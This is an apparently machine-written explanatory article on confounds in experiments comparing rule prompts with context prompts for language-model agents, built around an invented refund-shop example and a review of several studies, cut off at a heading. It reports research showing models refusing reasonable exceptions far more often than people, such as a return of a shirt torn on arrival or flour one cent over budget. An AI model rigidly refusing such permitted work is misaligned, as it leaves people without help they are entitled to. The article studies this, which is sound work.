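# Confounds in experiments comparing rule-based and context-rich prompts for language-model agents

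## What rule-versus-context experiments compare

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A developer can turn one into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as an order database or a payment system, and letting it act in several steps, reading the result of each tool call before making the next. Companies use agents to write software and to answer customers. The easiest way to steer an agent is to write a prompt, a set of instructions placed before every task.

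These prompts come in two broad styles. A rule prompt states what the agent should or should not do in named circumstances. A context prompt describes the situation, its purposes and the reasons behind the constraints, and leaves the agent to decide what to do. Researchers test which style works better by giving one to some agents and the other to others, then comparing how the agents behave. Each experimental condition is called an arm, and each complete attempt by an agent at one case is called a run.

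Two real prompts almost never differ in style alone. A confound is a difference between arms, other than the factor under study, that can itself change the result. Whether a particular difference counts as a confound depends on the estimand, the exact quantity the experimenters want to estimate. Experimenters can run one of these experiments without ever choosing an estimand.

Take an invented online shop with an agent that handles refunds. In the first arm the agent gets a rule prompt:

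> No refunds after 30 days; send refunds above $200 to a supervisor.

In the second arm it gets a context prompt:

> We accept returns for 30 days because our credit from the supplier expires then, and after that the shop bears the whole loss. Supervisors review refunds above $200 to check for fraud.

The test case is a parcel, worth less than $200, that the shop delivered 35 days late. The customer asks for a refund the day after it arrives. Whoever wrote the 30-day rule was thinking of people who change their minds, so this is an unanticipated case, meaning a test situation that none of the rules in the rule prompt were written for. Read literally, the rule still covers it if the 30 days start at purchase. The explanation doesn't quite settle the matter either. A refund would cost the shop money because the supplier credit has expired, but the shop caused the delay. Most shopkeepers would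 presumably give the refund, or at least ask a supervisor.

Suppose the agents with the rule prompt mostly refuse and the agents with the context prompt mostly pay. The explanation in the context prompt could have caused the difference, but so could the prompt's length, which is about three times that of the rule prompt, or a fact about supplier credit that the rule prompt lacks. The result therefore doesn't establish that explanations produce better behaviour than rules.

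### Two estimands

Experiments comparing rules with context can estimate two different effects. One is the effect of the form of instruction alone, which requires presenting the same facts as rules and as an explanation, at the same length and in the same place. The other is the effect of switching between the prompts practitioners would actually write, including any other differences between them, such as content, length and placement.

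Statisticians who study the effects of text on human readers have faced the same choice. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) models a writer who uses one property of language together with others that tend to occur with it, all of which affect the reader. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) splits a text into the feature under study and everything else. It defines the isolated effect of the feature as its average effect when everything else follows the same distribution with and without the feature. The natural effect lets the rest of the text vary as it usually does. For example, humour in film scripts comes with optimism, so the natural effect of humour includes some of the effect of optimism.

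Their definitions carry over to prompts with little change. Write Y(f, c) for the agent's average score when it receives content c in form f, where c covers the facts, the length, the position and whatever else is not form. Then:

- Form effect = average of Y(context, c) − Y(rule, c), with the same c on both sides.
- Switching effect = average of Y(context, c₁) − average of Y(rule, c₀), where c₁ is what people put into context prompts and c₀ is what they put into rule prompts.

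Adding and subtracting Y(rule, c₁) splits the switching effect into the form effect at c₁ and the effect of the extra content when the form stays a rule, Y(rule, c₁) − Y(rule, c₀). In a made-up example, the refund agent handles late parcels acceptably in 40% of runs with the rule prompt, 75% with the context prompt, and 65% in a third arm that attaches the two missing facts to the rules ("No refunds after 30 days, when supplier credit expires", and so on). The switching effect is 35 points, of which 25 come from content and 10 from form. With only the first two arms, this split would be indistinguishable from 5 points from content and 30 from form.

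Some published evidence suggests that content can account for most of such a gain. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested models that check a coding agent's proposed actions against a written policy. Adding examples and counterexamples improved detection of hazardous actions, and three strong models kept most of the improvement when the same material was written as prose.

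The supplier-credit fact is therefore a confound for the form effect but part of the treatment for the switching effect. The same is true of length, because real explanations are longer than real rules. Other differences confound both estimates because a practitioner would not encounter them when switching. Examples are spending a week polishing the context prompt and five minutes on the rules, or running the two arms on different versions of the model.

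Which effect matters depends on the claim. The shop owner, choosing between two drafts, needs the switching effect and may not care why one draft wins. Anyone claiming that reasons themselves make agents behave better than commands needs the form effect. Moving from one effect to the other without saying so is probably the easiest mistake to make in this literature.

Estimating the form effect, however, requires a condition that Lin and colleagues call overlap: whatever the rest of the text, the feature must have some chance of being present and some chance of being absent. For prompts, this means it must be possible to write every piece of content both as a rule and as context. Some content can't be written both ways. A rule that includes the reason for its 30-day limit is already partly an explanation, and an arbitrary procedure with no purpose behind it can't honestly be written as context.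 *Text-Transport* (2023) gives a related reason to prefer natural effects. Optimism nearly always occurs with positive emotion, so it is hard to say what the effect of optimism without that emotion would mean.

How well an experiment measures the switching effect depends on how closely its prompts resemble the ones people write. Software developers keep standing instructions for coding agents in context files, such as AGENTS.md, inside their projects. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined such files and found that a meaningful share of their content reads more like documentation than like instructions to an agent. An experiment that compares a pure list of commands with a pure explanation may therefore be testing two kinds of prompt that are both rare in practice.

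### Compliance and good judgment

Researchers need to define the outcome as carefully as the treatment. They can measure whether an agent complies with its rules, or whether it acts sensibly in cases the rules were not written for.

Compliance is easy to measure when a script can check the rule. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one such policy to the context files of 86 programming tasks, telling the agent to put a certain marker comment under the first line of every function it adds or changes. Compliance is much harder to score when the policy needs interpretation. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared automatic evaluators with human labels on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. On policy compliance, every evaluator had a weighted agreement between 0.595 and 0.672, lower than the 0.688 from marking every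 episode compliant. The human annotators converged only after the researchers narrowed the criterion to outcomes.

Good judgment is distinct from compliance, and the same action can score well on one and badly on the other. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave people and language models a case similar to the late parcel. A shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that was torn when it arrived. Of the human participants, 72.7% would process the return. The models refused in the great majority of runs, one of them on the ground that the shirt was not in its original condition. In another scenario, a friend has asked for flour at no more than $10 and the shop charges one cent more; 92.3% of people would buy it. People refused significantly less often than the models in most of the 60 combinations of scenario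 and severity, including all 60 for OpenAI's models and 48 for Google's. A compliance measure would give the models' refusals perfect scores. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may well have changed since, but the distinction between compliance and good judgment still holds.

DiSorbo and colleagues connect this to the economics of contracts. A complete contract would specify obligations for every possible situation. Writing one is impractical, so someone has to interpret the contract when an unforeseen situation arises. A rule prompt is incomplete in the same way. Agreement with a majority of survey participants may not be the right standard for how an agent should interpret such a prompt, and an experimenter who uses another standard should choose it before seeing any results.

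Remembered instructions raise the same issue. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes an agent whose memory records that the user generally prefers one model, Atlas, because it is familiar and quick to set up. The current task is to summarize finance reports, and the evidence favours another model, Boreal, which preserves figures better. An agent that picks Atlas complies with its memory but serves the user badly.

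A test of judgment also needs cases where the agent should follow the rule. If every case in the refund shop were a late parcel, an agent that ignored all rules would score highest. *From Literal to Liberal* (2025) proposes a prompt that asks the model to classify each rule as a hard constraint, such as a ban on sharing personal information, or a soft guideline, such as a $50 budget. In the refund shop, the 30-day limit looks soft and the supervisor's fraud check looks hard.

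### One study taken apart: Decision Context

Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, compared ways of giving an agent a memory for corrections, so that a user does not have to fix the same mistake in every new session. Their first finding, nicknamed the "Only Rules Rule", is that agents follow corrections more consistently when the corrections are compiled into directives than when they are retrieved as descriptions of what happened. This is close enough to the rule-versus-context question for people to cite it as an answer, although the study did not set out to compare rule prompts with context prompts.

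The benchmark has 71 scenarios, drawn from financial analysis and customer support. In each, the agent first works on one company and receives corrections, then is tested on a task about another company, where the same corrections should apply. Five memory systems, each more elaborate than the last, supplied text to an otherwise identical agent, with five runs per scenario. A second language model graded every output against a weighted checklist, and automatic checks could force a score of zero.

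| System | What the agent received | Tokens added per query | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| doc_naive | Raw pieces of past sessions | 1,705 | 55% |
| doc_chunk | Annotated pieces with less conversational filler, plus past correction rates | 1,063 | 63% |
| hybrid_raw | Past evidence found through a graph of linked records, at the start and again between tool calls | 1,651 | 70% |
| lucid_dc | The same, plus directives that a second model drew from failed tool calls, under a "MANDATORY" header | 1,641 | 82% |
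| forge_dc | Short directives compiled from both corrections and failures, each delivered when it applies | 159 | 95% |

The agent, its tools and its settings stayed the same, and only the added text varied at test time. This control helps attribute differences in results to the text, but it doesn't show which property of the text mattered.

The first two steps changed how the system stored and retrieved past evidence and how much of it reached the agent. They involved no compiled directives, but they raised the score from 55% to 70%, which is 15 of the 40 points between the lowest and highest scores.

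Directives first appear in lucid_dc, which gained another 12 points. Ten of the 71 scenarios test whether the agent learns from its own failed tool calls when no human has corrected it. On those ten, hybrid_raw scored 0% and lucid_dc 78%, which accounts for 11 of the 12 points. Over the other 61 scenarios, the gain was about one point. The earlier system had extracted no lessons from failed calls, so the new directives gave the agent conclusions it had not had in any form. The gain on those ten scenarios should therefore be credited to the added information, not to the imperative wording.

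Vahdat and Vaezipoor have a better argument for directive form within lucid_dc. They observed that the agent reliably followed the directives but often ignored the human corrections given as raw text alongside them. However, they give no figures, and the two kinds of text differed in more than form. The directives concerned tool calls, appeared in every run whether relevant or not, and were placed under the mandatory header.

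The last step, to 95%, turned human corrections into directives too, so it comes closest to changing the form while keeping the content. But much else changed at the same time. The system now merged duplicate corrections, dropped superseded ones and chose between users who disagreed. The added text shrank to a tenth of its former length. Directives that applied from the start came through a different channel, an invented exchange between user and assistant placed before the conversation, and the rest came between tool calls, when the relevant data appeared.

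In the neg_transfer scenario, an agent with no memory passes every time. The agent scores zero with doc_chunk, hybrid_raw or lucid_dc, but passes again with forge_dc. Since an agent can pass with an empty memory, the gain with forge_dc may come from what it leaves out and may have little to do with wording.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor acknowledge that their five stages are cumulative and do not isolate compilation, triggering, conflict resolution or placement. They repeated the benchmark on five more models and found forge_dc between 93% and 97% on each, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. These repetitions don't show which component is responsible, because the components were changed together every time.

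Two further tests come closer to isolating the effect of presentation. In the first, the original conversation stayed in the agent's context on 54 of the scenarios. Compliance was 69% with the conversation alone and 90% with forge_dc added. The agent could read the corrections in both arms, so the 21-point difference looks more like an effect of presentation. But on the ten scenarios about failed tool calls, the conversation alone scored zero and forge_dc scored above 80%. If all ten were among the 54, they would account for about 15 of the 21 points.

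The second test added a one-sentence reason to each directive, a small step from rule towards context. Vahdat and Vaezipoor report that compliance stayed flat or fell slightly on every model, but again give no figures. They suggest that a model given a reason evaluates the directive and sometimes overrides it. Tsuchida and colleagues found no such uniform pattern. With the reason added, their rate went from 78.0% to 77.2% on Claude Opus 5, from 71.6% to 49.4% on Claude Sonnet 5, and from 6.7% to 20.4% on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They used only one sentence per style, so the choice of sentence may explain part of these gaps.

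Even if giving reasons leads agents to override corrections more often, whether that counts as a failure depends on what the experiment scores. The Decision Context benchmark measures compliance with corrections. It includes scenarios on exceptions and on the limits of a correction's scope, so blind obedience would not earn full marks, but the target is still what the person who made the correction asked for. An agent that overrode a correction because its stated reason did not fit the case would normally lose points, even though we would want it to do this in the late parcel example. Reasons could therefore improve an agent's judgment even if an experiment finds that they do not improve compliance.

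Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, ran a tighter test of directive form, although on single responses rather than on agents with tools. They mentioned a rule in passing in a long history, for example that every public endpoint of a web service needs a rate limit, and then asked for work to which the rule applied. Their memory system retrieved the right passage in all 20 scenarios, but the model often failed to act on it. So they kept the retrieved memory fixed and changed only the text above it. The model applied the rule in 10 of 19 scored scenarios with no change, in 8 of 20 with a generic summary on top, and in 18 of 19 with a list of standing directives on top.

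The summary arm rules out the extra processing step as the explanation, at least on this version of the test. (On a harder version, the summary recovered much of the gain, scoring 66.7% compared with 42.1% for no change and 78.9% for the directives.) The summary and the directives still differed in two ways besides form. The header over the directives included an instruction to apply them to the current request, and the header over the summary did not. The extraction step also searched specifically for standing rules, whereas a summary of the "most important points" may well have left out a passing remark. Isolating form would require writing the same extracted items once as commands and once as a description of what the user had wanted and why, with the same header and position.

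## When one prompt carries more information

The context prompt in the refund shop already contains more facts than the rule prompt, and one more fact could easily decide the comparison. Suppose the owner adds the sentence "When we deliver late, the shop covers the cost" to the context prompt. The agent given that prompt now has the information it needs to handle the late parcel, but nothing in the rule prompt suggests that late deliveries are different. If the context agent does better, a rule containing the same fact might have worked just as well. Part of the gain in the Decision Context study also came from added information.

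The same error can favour rules. The rule "No refunds more than 30 days after delivery" would let the rule agent settle the late parcel by counting days, while an agent with the original context prompt would have to weigh the shop's loss against its fault. The rule agent would do better because the rule's author had thought about delivery dates, so the late parcel would no longer be an unanticipated case.

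*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) describes a similar case, in which agents answered questions about a payments database. Two of the four arms had a prompt listing forbidden operations, such as creating or deleting tables. Another arm had the full manual for the data in its prompt, but no such list. Across four models, agents with the manual submitted 115 statements of kinds that alter a database, while agents with the list submitted none. Nobody had told the agents with the manual not to alter the database, so this difference does not show that rules work better than documentation.

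### Facts that come from the test cases

A decisive fact can also get into a prompt because the prompt's author has seen the test cases. Someone who writes the context prompt after reading the cases, or revises it after watching the agent fail, will tend to explain the facts that decide them. This leakage probably favours context prompts in experiments on unanticipated cases. By definition, nobody may add a rule for such a case, so a new rule about late parcels would look like cheating, while a new sentence about the shop's attitude to late deliveries would look like background.

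It is hard to say how much leakage usually adds to scores. DABStep, the benchmark Ye used, has a public leaderboard with 2,199 submissions. Median accuracy on its hard tasks was 19.6% for organisations that submitted once and 54.2% for those that submitted at least 21 times. Ye points out that genuine improvement would produce the same pattern. The top system reached 89.95%, and its developers had checked its helper functions against known correct answers, which the benchmark permits. A score like that shows how well someone can prepare for a known set of questions, but is weaker evidence of performance on unseen ones.

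The usual control is to freeze the prompts before the first run. Ye's documentation file drew only on the benchmark's manual and a short accompanying description of the data. Ye fixed the file about 35 code revisions before the first run and stored a digital fingerprint of it with every result, so that later edits could be detected. On three of the four models, a defect recorded the wrong fingerprint for one arm's results, though other records show which file the agents loaded. Ye concedes that outsiders can't verify that the author had read no test questions while writing the file. Dividing the work would help, with one person writing the prompts, another writing the cases from a description of the shop, and neither seeing the other's work.

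The experimenter can also use the cases to detect a leak. For each case with a late parcel, they can add one where the parcel arrived on time and the customer asks for a refund on day 36. If the context agent pays the refund in both, it has become more lenient and isn't using the fact about late deliveries.

### Building an information-matched condition

An information-matched condition gives one arm the same decision-relevant facts as another, in a different form. The work starts with a list of every proposition in each prompt, including those that a prompt only implies. For the refund shop, with the extra sentence about late deliveries, the list looks like this:

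| Proposition | Rule prompt | Context prompt | Bears on the late parcel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds end after 30 days | Present | Present | Yes |
| Supplier credit expires after 30 days | Absent | Present | Yes |
| After that, the shop bears the whole loss | Absent | Present | Yes |
| The 30-day limit exists because the credit expires | Absent | Present | Yes |
| The shop covers the cost of late deliveries | Absent | Present | Yes |
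| The agent must send refunds above $200 to a supervisor | Present | Implied | No |
| Supervisors check for fraud | Absent | Present | No |

A reasonable standard for the last column is that a proposition bears on a case if adding or removing it could change what a sensible person would do. The experimenter should apply this standard to every test case. For example, the fraud check makes no difference when a cheap parcel is late, but it would matter for a $210 refund to a customer a supervisor had already cleared.

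Next, the experimenter adds each missing proposition to the other arm in that arm's form. For the rule prompt, the sentence about late deliveries could become "Charge the cost of late deliveries to the shop." This command conveys the same fact without mentioning refunds. "Refund customers whose parcels arrive late" would go too far, because it gives the rule agent a verdict that the context agent has to work out. The context prompt also needs an addition, because it describes what supervisors do but never quite includes instructions to involve them.

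Whoever fills in the last column has to look at the test cases, so matching could tailor the prompts to those cases. To reduce this risk, that person should only copy propositions that one of the prompts already contains. Copying all of them, whether or not they are relevant to a case, is safer still but makes the prompt longer.

The final step is to give human readers, or fresh copies of the model under test, one prompt each and quiz them on its facts, such as when the supplier credit expires or who pays when a parcel is late. The answers should be the same for both prompts. The quiz should run in separate conversations from the test cases, because the questions would draw the agent's attention to the facts that matter.

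### Beliefs that neither prompt states

Two prompts can pass a quiz on their stated facts and still leave the agent with different pictures of the shop. Survey researchers have studied the same problem in people. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, examined surveys that describe an imaginary situation and vary one detail, to learn how that detail affects opinion. Random assignment isn't enough for this, because a respondent who reads the detail may also revise other beliefs. The two versions are information equivalent if these background beliefs stay the same. With Z for the version a respondent reads and Bᵢ for respondent i's beliefs about the background, the condition is:

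Bᵢ(Z = 1) = Bᵢ(Z = 0) for every respondent i.

If the condition fails, the difference in answers has no necessary relation to the effect of the detail itself.

In their main experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country that was about to build a nuclear bomb. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. All then answered questions about ten background features that the basic version of the story left open. The two groups' answers differed on all ten. For instance, readers of the "democracy" version thought the country was more likely to be rich and to be an American ally. Asking respondents to treat the situation as general, and not about any real country, did little to reduce these differences. Specifying the country's trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences on those features and closely related ones, but left large differences on religion and region.

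A third method, which added an assassination attempt on an elected president to the story, worked much better. In one version the president died and the army took over. In the other the president survived and the country remained a democracy. Because luck had decided the type of government, respondents could infer much less from it about the rest of the country's characteristics.

Dafoe and colleagues call their background questions placebo tests, and a quiz on prompts should include some. The experimenter could ask about things neither prompt mentions, such as how often customers try to cheat the shop or whether the owner would punish an employee for an unauthorised refund. If the rule agent describes a stricter owner and more dishonest customers than the other agent does, the arms differ in more than their stated facts. Similar answers would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a model's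 answers may not reflect what drives its actions.

Adding more details to both prompts won't always help. Dafoe and colleagues warn that specifying one background feature can widen the difference in what readers assume about another. In their example, telling survey respondents that a country is in the Middle East strengthens their inference from its type of government to its religion, because the two are more closely correlated there than in the world as a whole. A long list of details can also make the situation unbelievable.

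### Varying the fact and the form separately

An information-matched condition shows how form matters when both agents know the decisive fact. To learn how much the fact itself contributes, the experimenter needs four arms: rule form and explanatory form, each with and without the fact. In the refund shop, both forms would first receive the facts about supplier credit, and only the sentence about late deliveries would vary. Here are some invented rates at which agents handle late parcels acceptably:

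| | Without the late-delivery fact | With the late-delivery fact |
|---|---|---|
| Rule form | 30% | 70% |
| Explanatory form | 35% | 80% |

Write Y(form, fact) for the rate in each cell. The design then identifies four effects:

- Y(rule, with) − Y(rule, without) = 40 points, the effect of the fact on an agent that gets rules.
- Y(explanation, with) − Y(explanation, without) = 45 points, the effect of the fact on an agent that gets an explanation.
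- Y(explanation, with) − Y(rule, with) = 10 points, the effect of form when both agents have the fact.
- Y(explanation, without) − Y(rule, without) = 5 points, the effect of form when neither has it.

An experiment that compared only a short rule with a full explanation would show a switching effect of 50 points, of which at most 10 come from the prompt's form.

The two form effects differ by 5 points, a difference statisticians call an interaction. The interaction would be much larger if rule agents with the fact had scored only 40%. The fact would then add 10 points when stated as a rule and 45 as part of an explanation, so agents would be using it mainly when it was explained. That would be strong evidence for context prompts, but a two-arm experiment could not detect it.

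Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) apply this logic to surveys in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*. Their designs provide or withhold information about a variable through which a treatment might work. The treatment's effect when that variable is held fixed is called its controlled direct effect. In the table, this is the 10-point effect of form when both agents have the fact. As Dafoe and colleagues note, this approach depends on the added information changing only beliefs about that variable, so the placebo questions still matter.

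### Ye's four arms

Ye's experiment comes closer than most to separating the effect of information from the effects of other changes that come with it. DABStep tests agents on a database of 138,236 payments. To answer a question about fees, an agent has to write a query in SQL, a language for searching databases. The hard part is knowing what the data mean. For example, a blank in the fee table means the fee rule applies to every value, but someone unfamiliar with the table would probably read it as "unknown".

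Ye wrote this knowledge into a "data contract", a file that describes the data and lists the permitted tables and forbidden operations. Agents can look up its entries through tools. A script produced a hollow version by deleting every description and formula while keeping the names, structure and restrictions. Agents with the hollow contract had the same nine tools and the same instruction to look things up, but each lookup returned a message that no documentation was available. An automatic check confirmed that no six-word sequence from the manual remained.

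The table gives each model's accuracy on 332 hard tasks, except for DeepSeek, which has 226 because rate limits interrupted its run.

| Arm | Documentation | Tools | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | None | Three basic tools | 13.9% | 22.6% | 22.9% | 37.0% |
| Hollow | Emptied contract | Nine contract tools | 19.3% | 22.6% | 38.0% | 51.2% |
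| Manual | Whole manual in the prompt | Three basic tools | 22.9% | 42.9% | 23.8% | 50.3% |
| Contract | Full contract, looked up as needed | Nine contract tools | 55.1% | 56.6% | 68.4% | 77.4% |

Comparing the hollow and full contracts isolates the effect of content best. Restoring the deleted text raised accuracy by 26 to 36 points on every model. Moving from the bare database to the hollow contract, which adds tools and procedure but no documentation, raised it by 0 to 15 points. DABStep's correct answers are not public, so Ye reconstructed them from graded leaderboard submissions. The reconstruction is slightly lenient, but Ye estimates that this shifts any comparison between the contract and another arm by at most about 3 points, which is too little to explain these gaps.

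An emptied contract isn't a perfectly neutral control, because agents kept searching it. On Claude Sonnet 5, they looked up individual metrics 1,620 times and found nothing each time. If these searches lowered their scores, the experiment overstates the effect of the contract's content. Any such drop can't have been large, however, because agents with the emptied contract did at least as well as agents with only the database on every model.

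The gain also appeared where the information was relevant. The contract mostly explains fees, and 294 of the 332 hard tasks ask about fees. On the other 38, the contract arm had no detectable advantage over the manual arm (9 correct answers to 4 on GLM, 8 to 9 on DeepSeek, 11 to 8 on Claude and 11 to 10 on GPT). These numbers are too small to prove much, but they suggest that the contract helped by supplying particular facts more than by making the agents more careful in general. On the easy tasks, the manual arm did best on every model. For four of the 13 tasks behind its lead on Claude, the answer appears word for word in the manual.

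The comparison between the manual and the contract is harder to interpret. Both contain documentation, yet the contract arm scored 14 to 45 points higher. Ye attributes this to delivery, because an agent with the contract could fetch one relevant entry while an agent with the manual had to find it in a prompt of 24,177 characters. Giving two arms the same facts evidently doesn't ensure that agents will use them equally. For a question about the average fee on a €50 credit transaction, both arms had the rule about blanks, but only the contract agent applied it and got the right answer. The manual agent ignored the blank rows and got the same wrong answer as an agent with no documentation.

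But the arms didn't provide quite the same facts. The contract includes seven sentences of interpretation, three of which go beyond the manual. One explains that some columns use an empty list where the manual leads the reader to expect a blank. Agents could have discovered this from the data, but only the contract arm stated it explicitly. Reversing this convention changes the answer on 87 of the 97 tasks that depend on the full set of fee rules. Ye acknowledges the mismatch and says that separating the effect of delivery from the effect of content would require a fifth arm, with the seven sentences removed.

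The mismatch also affects Ye's evidence about how agents used the rules. On those 97 tasks (69 for DeepSeek), Ye checked whether the submitted queries expressed all six ideas a correct answer needs. Contract agents did so in 39% to 98% of tasks, depending on the model, and manual agents in 3% to 9%. The empty-list convention is one of the six, so this measure penalizes manual agents for omitting something the manual never mentions.

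Ye also ran a check that other experimenters could copy, turning the contract's own formulas into ready-made queries. These queries produced the correct answer on all 176 tasks they covered, so the contract contained enough information for those tasks. Agents with the contract still answered only 60.8% of these tasks correctly on GLM and 94.9% on GPT-5.6 Sol. For the refund shop, a person could try to work out the right action for each case from one prompt alone. If that is impossible, a failure is weak evidence about the agent's judgment.

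The experiment concerns only documentation for database queries. It can't show whether reasons work better than rules, because learning what a blank cell means takes no moral or practical judgment and the contract mixes explanations with exact formulas. But missing content can lower an agent's score by 26 points or more, even when its tools and instructions stay the same. A difference that large could easily hide an effect of the prompt's form or be mistaken for one.

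### What the Rule-Intent Distinction prompt adds

In October 2025, *From Literal to Liberal* tested its Rule-Intent Distinction prompt on 20 scenarios, using only GPT-4o. The prompt tells the model to sort hard constraints from soft guidelines, identify the user's goal, compare the consequences of following and breaking the rule, and justify a decision. In each scenario, an instruction conflicts with its apparent purpose. In one, an employee submits expenses a day late after medical leave.

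The baseline prompt gave the scenario and asked for a yes or no with a brief reason. A second prompt added "Let's think step by step." GPT-4o's answers matched the predetermined ones in 80% of scenarios with the baseline, 75% with the step-by-step prompt and 95% with the Rule-Intent prompt. Its reasoning scored 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8 out of 2, respectively.

All three conditions contained the same facts about each scenario, but they weren't fully matched on information, because the Rule-Intent prompt adds guidance on priorities as well as a procedure. According to the prompt, the model's main function is to achieve the user's underlying goal, and breaking a soft guideline, such as a budget, may be acceptable if it serves that goal better. The prompt also includes sample consequences to compare: failing the primary goal or going 1% over budget.

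Two of the scenarios involve small overspending. A laptop costs $1,501.50 against a budget of $1,500, and catering costs $5,050 against a budget of $5,000. The catering is 1% over, exactly the figure in the prompt. The agent already approved the catering in the baseline, so this overlap made no difference there. It refused the laptop in the baseline but bought it with the Rule-Intent prompt.

The laptop scenario is one of only three that account for the whole gain from 80% to 95%. In another, the model used an external software library after the user had forbidden them. In the third, it exceeded a strict 500-word limit to fit in character backstories that the user had also requested. The answer key lists both of these choices as aligned with human judgment, which is debatable. Three changes in the same direction are also weak evidence, because three changes would all go in the same direction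 a quarter of the time even if the two prompts were equally good.

Every correct answer in the key departs from the literal instruction, so a prompt that told the model to break any inconvenient rule could have scored 100%. The only Rule-Intent answer marked wrong was a refusal to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes. The paper treats this refusal as evidence that the method makes a model appropriately cautious about safety, but GPT-4o also refused with the other two prompts.

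A fairer baseline would state the same permission and the same classification of budgets as ordinary rules, and the test would include small breaches that are unacceptable. Even then, the study would provide little evidence about context prompts as defined here, because the Rule-Intent prompt describes no particular situation and gives no reason for any particular constraint. It is a set of mandatory steps for handling rules, so it is closer to a rule prompt.

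### Exceptions without extra facts

DiSorbo and colleagues tried prompts that changed how models reasoned but added no information about the case. They asked models to apply one of three ethical frameworks, such as virtue ethics or consequentialism. The models argued in the style of the assigned framework but still mostly refused to make exceptions. Under consequentialism, GPT-4o declined to buy the flour at one cent over the limit, partly because the friend might feel that their instructions had been ignored.

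The framework contained no information about how much the friend cared about a cent, so the model had to guess. Most human participants made the opposite guess from the same text. The gap between people and models may therefore come partly from different background beliefs, which is the failure of information equivalence that Dafoe and colleagues describe. Adding a sentence saying that a few cents don't matter might close much of the gap, but it would change the information in the prompt rather than the style of reasoning.

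Asking for step-by-step moral reasoning helped a little. Before the change, GPT-4o mini's refusal rates differed from people's by 45.3 percentage points on average, and afterwards by 40.6. Much larger improvements came from fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, in this case people's decisions. The table gives the average gap in refusal rates between each model and people:

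| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 points | 37.4 points |
| Yes-or-no decisions | 29.3 points | 16.2 points |
| Decisions with explanations | 15.9 points | 21.9 points |

DiSorbo and colleagues conclude from the GPT-4o results that models need to learn how people reach decisions as well as which decisions they reach. Information is a confound here too, because an explanation such as "It's only a penny more" identifies the feature of the case that mattered, unlike a bare "yes". GPT-4o did better with 50 explanations per scenario than with 303 yes-or-no answers, so the number of examples can't explain its gain, but the extra content could. Gemini did slightly better without explanations, so the extra content doesn't always help.

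Their scenarios also suggest a good way to tell judgment from leniency, which is to vary the size of the breach. Among people, 90.6% refused a delivery 15 miles outside the permitted area, while 59.6% approved one 0.01 miles outside it. Models without fine-tuning refused almost regardless of size. The refund experiment could similarly vary the length of the delay. An agent that understands the reason for a limit should respond to such differences, but one that is merely permitted to bend rules may not.

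### Inferences that only a reason permits

A reason lets an agent infer things that a rule does not, which may make exact matching seem impossible in principle. Suppose the refund shop sells a kettle whose supplier gives 60 days' credit. An agent that knows the shop has a 30-day limit because credit normally expires after 30 days can infer that refunding the kettle on day 45 would cost the shop nothing. An agent told only "No refunds after 30 days" can't infer this.

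Most of this difference disappears once the rule prompt contains the facts about supplier credit, since the agent can reason from them whether they appear in a command or a description. The facts alone don't include how they relate to the 30-day limit. A rule can state that connection too ("Apply the 30-day limit to avoid losses on expired credit"), but it is then already partly an explanation. The prompts would then differ only in whether they command or describe, which may be too narrow a comparison for someone who wants to know whether reasons help.

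A harder version of the objection concerns what an agent infers from the author's decision to explain at all. Psychologists have long argued about a similar effect in people, who rate minced beef more favourably when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an explanation on which "75% lean" also suggests that beef is usually less lean than this. Sher and McKenzie (2006) therefore set a stricter standard in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, under which two wordings are information equivalent only if the speaker's choice between them supports no inference relevant to the decision.

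Rules and explanations will often fail that standard. An owner who explains the 30-day limit seems to invite discretion, while one who gives only a prohibition seems to want obedience. Neither prompt states what the owner wants, so the list of propositions would omit it. However, some effects of wording may not depend on such inferences. Leong (2017) describes a rival account of the beef example, in which the word "lean" leads people to think of favourable evidence first, and therefore to think of more of it.

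Whatever an agent infers from the two drafts is part of the effect of switching prompts. If the claim is that knowing a rule's purpose helps agents with unanticipated cases, the experiment should measure how they handle the kettle. Both prompts should then say when supplier credit expires, but only one should connect the expiry to the limit. Adding "Refund the kettle until day 60" to the rule prompt would remove the effect under study.

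The inferences confound any claim that explanatory wording improves the behaviour of agents who have the same information and authority. The remedy is to state the agent's authority in both prompts, for instance "You may make exceptions when the shop is at fault." Experimenters could also borrow from the assassination story and tell the agent that the shop chose the style of its instructions by lottery, so the style is not evidence about the owner. Agents might not believe this, and a lottery did not fully balance people's beliefs when Dafoe and colleagues tried one in a study of workplace childcare.

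Stating the agent's authority is simpler, and experimenters can vary it like any other fact. If the context prompt loses its advantage once both prompts give the agent the same discretion, the explanation helped mainly by implying permission, and the owner could get the same result by adding one sentence to the rules.

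## When one prompt is longer

The refund shop's context prompt has 32 words and its rule prompt has 12, and the lengths can still differ after both prompts contain the same facts. Extra text can dilute the instruction that matters, either by surrounding it with other material or by giving the agent more instructions to follow at once. It can also make the agent more careful, whatever the text is about. Context prompts are usually longer, so dilution tends to hurt their results and extra care tends to help them. Sometimes the rule prompt is longer, which reverses both biases. For example, a shop that adds a rule after every mistake could end up with 80 rules where a paragraph of explanation would have covered most cases.

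### Dilution by irrelevant text

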